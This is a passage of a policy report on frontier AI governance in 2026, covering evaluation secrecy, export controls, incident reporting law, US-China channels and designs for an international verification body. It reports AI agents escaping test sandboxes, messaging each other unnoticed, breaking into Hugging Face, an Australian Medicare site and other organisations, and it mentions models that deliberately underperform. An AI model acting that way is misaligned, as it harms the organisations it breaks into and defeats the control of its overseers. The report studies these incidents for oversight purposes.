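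The public had to take some of the November findings on trust because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR says some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what was redacted. It also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't check how METR chose between them.

Anthropic's stated reason, that the evidence could speed up other developers, has a safety rationale, since faster rivals would also produce risky models sooner. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. Either way, it is a stronger reason not to publish the evidence than not to show it to a government that can keep it secret, as the EU AI Office must do with companies' reports.

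METR saw records that the UK institute would not normally get from testing a model, but it could work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agreed. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could refuse to invite it back, and governments would then lose their best outside source on how fast that company is advancing.

### Security, export law and secrecy

Anthropic and the White House both justified restricting access as a way to give defenders time. Anthropic wanted companies to repair widely used software before attackers had a similar model, while the White House wanted to secure American systems first.

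Anthropic's version gives people everywhere some protection. If Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, a hospital in Leeds also gets the update. But many weaknesses lie in an organisation's own software or network setup, and the hospital benefits much less if the only people using the model to look for these weaknesses work in the United States.

The White House's argument is also weaker for a testing institute than for ordinary users. The UK institute wants the model to find out what it can do, and the two governments already share intelligence. A better security argument is that testing can itself be dangerous. In the British tests of Mythos 5, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the safeguards, and the model tried to attack real people. That is a reason to require stricter isolation from every tester rather than to choose testers by nationality, especially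 since models also escaped from American companies' own tests.

Export controls select by nationality. They let the government act quickly without a new law, but they can shut out a British specialist or a foreign engineer at Anthropic while admitting a careless American company. Chatham House says its experts don't expect tighter restrictions to fully prevent valuable AI technology from spreading. The UK institute's finding that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind in cyber abilities supports this view. A restriction can allow some months for repairs, but it probably can't keep the ability in one country for long.

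Some observers think Washington had motives beyond security in this narrow sense. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a national asset. American officials could see a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models as an attempt by foreign governments to control American technology. McBride called any UK strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal suggests he was too pessimistic about the near future, but a decision the White House can reverse within a month is a weak basis for a national testing programme.

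### Unequal protection and missing checks

The first European objections were about protection against attacks. Claudia Plattner, who heads the BSI, told Politico that it was an urgent question whether tools like Mythos would eventually be on sale to anyone, with consequences for European security and sovereignty. An agency that has not tried such a tool must prepare for attacks it knows mainly from the developer's description. Chatham House warns that a "trusted partners" scheme would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. It also argues that excluding allies and their institutes does not make the United States readier for a cross-border crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the shared evidence needed to manage one.

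In April, Bengio told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. By September the US government was deciding too, but this hardly answers his concern, because other governments still depended on a choice they could not influence and the American tests were partly secret.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion of the UK institute a "worrying precedent". He said the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, sending models only to American government testers means fewer skilled people look for dangerous weaknesses before launch, which makes Americans less safe too. It also leaves no second institute's conclusions to compare with CAISI's, and the joint tests described earlier showed how much results depend on the testers' choices.

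Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require companies to have a model tested before selling it in Britain. It would not cover a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations, and it could not overrule an American export ban.

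The EU now faces the same limit, although its AI Office has had the power to demand access since August. If the Office ordered Anthropic to give it access to a model while the US government barred all foreigners from using it, the company would have to break one of the two laws or withdraw the model from the European market. In June, when only the American directive applied, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

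## Incidents in 2026 and the channels for reporting them

Several AI incidents in 2026 began in developers' own tests, which no government could observe. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems. Some of the affected organisations learned of the intrusions only when the developer told them, weeks or months later.

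### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several models to measure how well the models could hack. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but some got out while looking for answers to tasks they could not solve. On 11 July, without being instructed to, they entered Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team at the company saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after agents caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. OpenAI told the supplier of the affected software about a flaw in its product, as is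 routine in the software industry, but there is no similar routine for warning outsiders that agents have got around their restrictions.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company linked its agents to the intrusion. By the end of 21 July it had told Hugging Face and the public. European Commission officials say that OpenAI informed them before it went public. Given these dates, they can only have been told a day or so earlier.

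OpenAI acknowledged its role ten days after the break-in, which is fairly quick for a security incident, but about eight weeks after the sighting in late May. Axios put the longer delay in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigation. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that many details were already public by then and points to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

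### Slower discoveries in Australia and at Anthropic

The Australian government heard about its incident much later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent runs and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

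The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours, and staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the flaw nine days after the email was sent. Australia has a testing institute and a seat in the Network, yet OpenAI's warning reached the institute only by way of the public inbox. When the breach became public later that month, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

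OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the resulting review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told otherwise. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

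The review had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across it in August while compiling material for METR, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer told the organisation | Public |
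|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Australian website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | By 24 July | 27 July (reached two of three) | 30 July |

Finding an incident often took longer than reporting it. In the Australian case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. Anthropic took about three months to find its April incident but only three days to start contacting the organisations. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. It would also favour a company that never reads its logs, because the deadline doesn't start until the company discovers an incident. Reporting rules for AI therefore probably also need to require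 companies to search for incidents.

### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs the main channel between companies. Its director told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026)). All its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

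The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement: weaknesses in models, such as ways to bypass safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Progress Update*, from a year later, specifically mentions chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks.

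Sharing is voluntary, so no event automatically triggers a report. Each company decides what to share with the other member firms. The Forum's mandate also includes sharing with governments and civil society, but the announcement of the agreement describes voluntary sharing between firms. Hugging Face, xAI and Mistral AI are not members, and neither is any Chinese developer. A warning from OpenAI through this channel in late May could have reached Anthropic but not Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into six weeks later.

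The categories also seem to assume a human attacker. An agent leaving its test environment on its own is neither a jailbreak nor an attempt to steal a model. A member could probably report the event as a capability of concern, but only if the member's staff understood what they had seen.

The Forum doesn't treat the agreement as an incident-reporting system. Its slides for NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, describe incident reporting as something a company does after the event, within a fixed time and usually to an authority. The public has to rely on the law for that kind of reporting.

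### What developers must tell governments

California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. The report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

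- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

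The break-ins of 2026 apparently injured nobody, so only the law's provision on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, but a lawyer could argue that a hacking test is designed to produce hacking. That argument is weak, since OpenAI wanted the agents to attack targets inside the test environment, not to leave it. A lawyer could also argue that the agents got around the controls without deceiving anyone, which is harder to answer. A developer that read the law carefully could therefore conclude that it had nothing to report.

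Outsiders can't easily check what a developer concluded, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state office is to publish anonymised annual summaries. New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. EU law sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days and covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

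Neither state law creates a channel for passing reports to foreign governments, so even a prompt report to California's government might not have helped Australia's. Both laws also place the duty to report on developers, although an incident can happen during a test run by another organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute was running the test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute itself made the incident public on 4 August, but a private testing firm might be less willing to do so.

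Developers can also brief governments voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) gives examples of what they might cover, such as a new capability or early findings from red-teaming. These briefings can take place before anything has gone wrong, which is an advantage over compulsory reports. But officials hear only what the company considers useful to share.

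### Public databases and the OECD's definitions

Public databases, by contrast, are open to any reader, and companies do not have to contribute to them. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from the public. The OECD's monitor, described earlier, collects its cases from news reports.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the monitor dated 1 September, describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July. Its summary was written by AI. Anthropic disclosed the January incident eight days later. A database like this is useful for counting and comparing incidents, but it can't give early warning because the press has to find out about them first.

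The OECD has also published definitions that governments can share. In 2024 it defined an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, so that reports from different countries would contain comparable information.

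The OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards fits the events at OpenAI well. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as an incident because it harmed another company's property. The sighting in late May would count as a hazard because agents that can reach the internet without permission could plausibly do damage there. California's law doesn't clearly cover either event. The OECD's definitions don't require anyone to report anything, but governments that used them could at least agree on what had happened, even if their laws required different responses.

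### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are short and almost identical. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

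The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council expected it "in November", the timing also given in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, probably because, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), they had already discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier.

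Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and neither government names the office that will send and receive messages or promises to do anything after an alert. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added some detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue was to cover sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

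It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the main result was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of a dialogue session or announced that the incident channel was working. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

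The channel could be useful even if it carries few messages. Suppose an agent under test at an American company broke into a Chinese electricity company. Beijing would see an attack from American servers and might suspect the US government. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, provided Beijing believed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before such a crisis. They also note that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the governments promised at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, so an AI channel would not be their only way to communicate in a crisis.

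But a government can only pass on what it knows. If the website that OpenAI's agent entered in June had been Chinese and OpenAI had handled the case the same way, the US government might have had nothing to tell China for almost three months. China would have a different problem, because many of its best models are open-weight. An incident may happen on a user's own computers, where the developer has no logs to search.

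Rivalry also discourages both sides from reporting. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to AI chips, and Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reported a serious fault in a Chinese model would have reason to expect Washington to use the report to argue for more restrictions.

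### How aviation gets people to report

Aviation had a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

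The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a confidential reporting programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA has run the programme since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and issues alerts about hazards. The system has received more than two million reports.

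The FAA gives pilots a personal reason to report their mistakes. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Accidents must be reported, and an independent board investigates them.

AI lacks several of the conditions that make this work. The FAA can offer immunity as an incentive because pilots have reason to fear punishment. No American agency licenses AI developers, and California's law covers so few events that waiving its penalties would be little reward. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had noticed nothing. A developer that doesn't report an incident is therefore much more likely than an airline to escape attention.

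Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect an AI company. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, but only a few companies test agents at the frontier, and the technical details of an incident could easily identify one of them. A pilot's report rarely contains anything valuable to a rival airline, while a report about a frontier model may reveal what the company's next product can do.

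AI companies keep far more complete records than most pilots could. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for incidents nobody had noticed at the time. This makes a duty to search more practical in AI than in most industries.

### Liability and exposed weaknesses

Companies have two understandable reasons not to report incidents. An affected organisation could use the report as evidence in a lawsuit, and an attacker could learn from it about a weakness the company has not yet fixed. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief therefore calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing.

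The worry about weaknesses is easier to address, because a company can first warn those who need to act and publish later. OpenAI acknowledged its role within two days of the alert and published the technical details five weeks afterwards. Anthropic published an account of its incidents but withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Companies can be even more cautious by reporting confidentially to a regulator, as long as the regulator can keep the reports secure.

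Liability is more difficult. If the affected organisation already knows who broke in, a report adds little legal risk, since a court can order the company to hand over its records anyway. The risk is much greater if the organisation hasn't noticed, because it may never sue unless somebody tells it. But such an organisation also most needs a warning, so that it can change its passwords and check what was taken. Reports should therefore never be kept confidential from the organisation that suffered the break-in. A law could instead prevent courts from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the organisation free to sue using other records.

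A neutral clearing house could also help by receiving confidential reports, warning affected organisations, and passing the technical lessons to other developers without naming the source. The Frontier Model Forum already does part of this work, but it depends on the companies and has only six members. In the United States, CAISI has the expertise and, like NASA, cannot punish those who report to it. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which banned foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June. Developers would want a legal guarantee that their reports would not be used in later export orders.

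A confidential reporting system could lose the benefits of publicity. OpenAI's public statement led Anthropic to start a search within two days, and that search uncovered three break-ins. A private notice to a regulator might not have prompted the search unless the regulator had quickly warned other developers. A clearing house would therefore need to issue alerts within days and publish enough for outsiders to see whether companies had acted on them.

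Governments could follow aviation's example by requiring reports of actual break-ins and protecting companies and their employees from penalties when they promptly report a near miss. The sighting at OpenAI in late May would have qualified for this protection. If OpenAI had reported it then and a clearing house had warned other developers, Anthropic might have checked its own tests almost two months earlier.

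## Proposals for an international body that can verify

A clearing house for incidents would have to rely on what developers reported, and most of the arrangements described so far have the same weakness. Verification means that an outside party checks whether a claim about AI development is true or a commitment has been kept. No international body has the power to do this for frontier AI. In September 2026, leaders of about 20 countries suggested exploring an institution that could. In October, about 400 researchers asked for a body with a narrower task. In November, governments and AI companies signed a joint declaration in Paris with many promises on testing and information sharing but no new institution.

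### The September call

As of 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists as signatories the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) reports 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. The Call stayed open for signature, so the list may have grown since.

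The leaders asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They did not explain who would make the testing mandatory, though only a legislature can stop a company from abandoning its own commitment to test. The leaders also asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.

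They asked the UN's member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses a capability threshold. This was both their most ambitious request and their most cautious. The word "enable" leaves open whether the institution would send its own inspectors or only help governments check each other.

A threshold that triggers a meeting would be useful because governments would not have to wait for one of them to raise the alarm. But they would need to agree beforehand on the test and how to score it. The UK institute's ten attempts with Mythos Preview, for example, scored 30% or 69% depending on the scoring rule. With a threshold of 50%, only one of the rules would have triggered a meeting.

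### What speakers asked of the Security Council

France, which chaired the UN Security Council in September, called a high-level meeting on AI for the 23rd. The four outside speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats. He also argued that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe.

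Amodei asked most directly for verification, proposing systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He also wanted global standards for testing models, a way to tell other countries about incidents that affect global security, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These measures would put a leading developer at less of a disadvantage than they might seem to, since common standards would also apply to its rivals. But inspectors would need to see the kind of material that Anthropic redacted from METR's report later that autumn.

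After OpenAI's agents broke into his company, Delangue suggested making it compulsory to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could check a developer's account of an incident. He also warned against describing AI in frightening, humanlike terms and wanted wider use of open-source tools to keep a few companies or countries from controlling the technology.

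The governments were further apart. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report their positions for Xinhua:

- France's foreign minister said that capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged countries to write rules together within the UN and build a global system of AI governance.
- China's ambassador called for solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security, so that AI benefits humanity.
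- Michael Kratsios, who spoke for the United States as head of the White House science office, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to press pause.
- Russia's deputy ambassador put human control of AI first, but said that each state should decide on the controls at national level. International talks should be between governments, inclusive and based on consensus.

Russia's position is the hardest to combine with an inspectorate, because it leaves the controls to the states that inspectors would check. China's statement is general enough to fit almost any design. President Trump had been clearer the day before, when he told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate, the Secretary-General asked for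 a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Two days after the Council met, however, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. The administration evidently objects less to a bilateral arrangement than to a global institution.

### The researchers' appeal

On 13 October, scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes the body they want. It would set standards for containment, meaning the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment, and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually be public. The researchers said developers should at first isolate advanced models from outside networks and accept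 independent oversight. They wanted organisations that build or test such models to adopt strict containment immediately, without waiting for governments to set up the body.

The researchers considered voluntary commitments insufficient. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, but there was no formal way to enforce them.

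The appeal is narrower than the September call, which covers frontier AI in general, so it is easier to carry out. Inspectors can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model is safe. Anthropic's incidents happened because a misconfiguration left tests connected, and an inspection could find that kind of fault.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. He may be right about the incidents, but this is a weak reason to reject containment standards, since aviation and nuclear inspectors mostly look for bad engineering. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. That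 is more plausible for models on sale in Europe than for a model that a company tests only in California.

### The Paris Declaration

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety on 9 November, which about 50 people attended in Paris or by video. Governments that signed the resulting declaration have published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four research and civil society organisations. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. Timing probably explains part of the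 difference, since the declaration was open to new signatures.

The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Call by 10 November, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so the American government knew what was being proposed. Only five of the countries that had signed the September call appear on either Paris list. Germany, Australia and Singapore are among the September signatories missing from both.

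Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results. If they do, a ministry without a testing institute could compare models more easily. The signatories also expect the Network to help make results comparable.

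The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their most concrete promise is to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, which European law may not cover. But this promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so a company that releases an open-weight model has no duty to stop copies running on other people's computers. The developers also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that gives testers very little time today could continue to do that.

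Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised that laws should clarify who is liable when an AI system causes large-scale damage across borders. All the signatories committed to sharing information about incidents and to early warning systems. But they only "recognize the value" of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. This is less ambitious than in September, when leaders wanted to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

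The published texts don't all mention verification. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect, because the word appears only in a summary of the discussions. The nearest commitment is to independent evaluation overseen by national authorities.

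CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. The criticism is mostly fair, since the text has no deadlines, no penalties and no shared limit on acceptable risk. The declaration mentions the 2024 Seoul commitments but is weaker than them in one respect, because it omits the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's threshold.

Two leading American developers signed even though their government did not, and stricter terms might have meant fewer signatures. This is a good argument for having held the meeting, but signatures are only useful if someone later checks what the signatories did. The repository would be the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether it exists.

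### London and Shanghai

The United Kingdom holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports after the Paris meeting that the UK government wants to take international AI standards to the group. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But its leaders decide by consensus, so the American government could block any agreement it regards as a "globalist scheme". An agreement on testing methods or incident notices seems much more likely than one on inspections.

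China's candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. A year later, 29 countries agreed to found it. The aims China presented were to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI, and did not include inspecting developers. The priorities at the Global Dialogue in Geneva suggest that many governments will find access to AI more attractive than a regime that mainly restricts it. The organisation could take on safety checks later, but members that joined for the technology might resist them.

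### A commission, an auditor or an inspectorate

Researchers have proposed several designs for an international body, which differ mainly in how much the body would inspect directly. One of the more modest designs is a scientific commission. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes one made up of experts, who would build agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report now do much of this work. A commission can be set up quickly because it needs no access to secrets, but it cannot verify what developers report.

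In a second design, national regulators would inspect companies and an international body would audit the regulators. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed it in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, also from 2023. The body would write minimum standards for overseeing AI, and each country would pass laws to apply them. The body would then check whether each country's regulator had the necessary powers and staff and used them, and certify the countries that passed. Certified countries could refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries or to sell them AI chips.

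Trager and colleagues model their proposal on existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation and leaves it to them to oversee the airlines. The Financial Action Task Force similarly assesses how well governments combat money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but banks treat customers from countries on its lists with more suspicion, so governments work hard to get their countries removed.

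The design keeps most company secrets inside each company's own country. It also depends on that country's regulator, which may be weak or want to protect a favored domestic company. The United States currently has no federal law that requires testing before release, so an honest auditor would have to fail it, even though most of the leading developers are based there. Other countries could not easily respond by refusing to sell it chips, because American companies design most of them.

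The third design is an inspectorate that gathers its own evidence. Its usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Governments declare the nuclear material they have, and inspectors compare the declarations with records, measurements and what they see on visits.

### What inspectors would count

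An AI inspectorate would probably start by tracking chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Manufacturers would report which chips they had sold and to whom, and owners would report where the chips were. Inspectors would compare the two lists and visit a sample of sites to read serial numbers. Chips on the manufacturers' list but not the owners' would be the first sign of a hidden data centre.

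Data centres would come next. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, draws 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the servers and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. An owner could hardly hide such a site from satellites or the electricity company, though a smaller one in an ordinary industrial building would be much harder to spot.

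Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing, so developers would also declare large training runs. Inspectors could then compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. At full speed an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common format for training. In practice a large run might reach 40% of that. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, the imagined site could therefore perform

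100,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose the owner declares a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another 3 × 10²⁵ for serving customers. About 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations are then unexplained, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. The owner might have trained an undeclared model. But if the chips had averaged 35% of full speed instead of 40%, they would have performed only about 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the declared work would account for nearly all of them, so a small error in estimating efficiency can hide a large training run.

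Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. A large reprocessing plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Because measurement alone isn't enough, its inspectors also rely on cameras, seals and unannounced visits. AI inspectors would need something similar, such as trustworthy records from the chips.

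*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes one way to get those records. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in their memory. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared training run each one came from, using a transcript of the run that includes the training data, the code and regular checkpoints.

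Inspectors could check a transcript without repeating the whole run. Suppose it has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints, and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If inspectors choose 30 stretches at random, rerun them and compare the results, they have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.9³⁰), using about 3% of the original computation. The chance falls when fewer stretches are false, to about 26% if there are only ten.

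Finally, the developer would declare which evaluations it had run, on which version of the model, and with what tools and token limits. Inspectors could repeat some of the tests. They would also need to know that the model they tested is the one the company uses. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, would help, because changing a single number in the model changes the code. But companies update models often, and the UK institute's results with two checkpoints of Mythos Preview suggest that an update can matter. The inspectorate would need a rule for when a change is large enough to require new tests.

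Even a perfect inspection of this kind would confirm only that the tests took place and that the results were accurate. A model that deliberately underperformed would still pass. More inspectors won't solve this problem, which requires better evaluation methods.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

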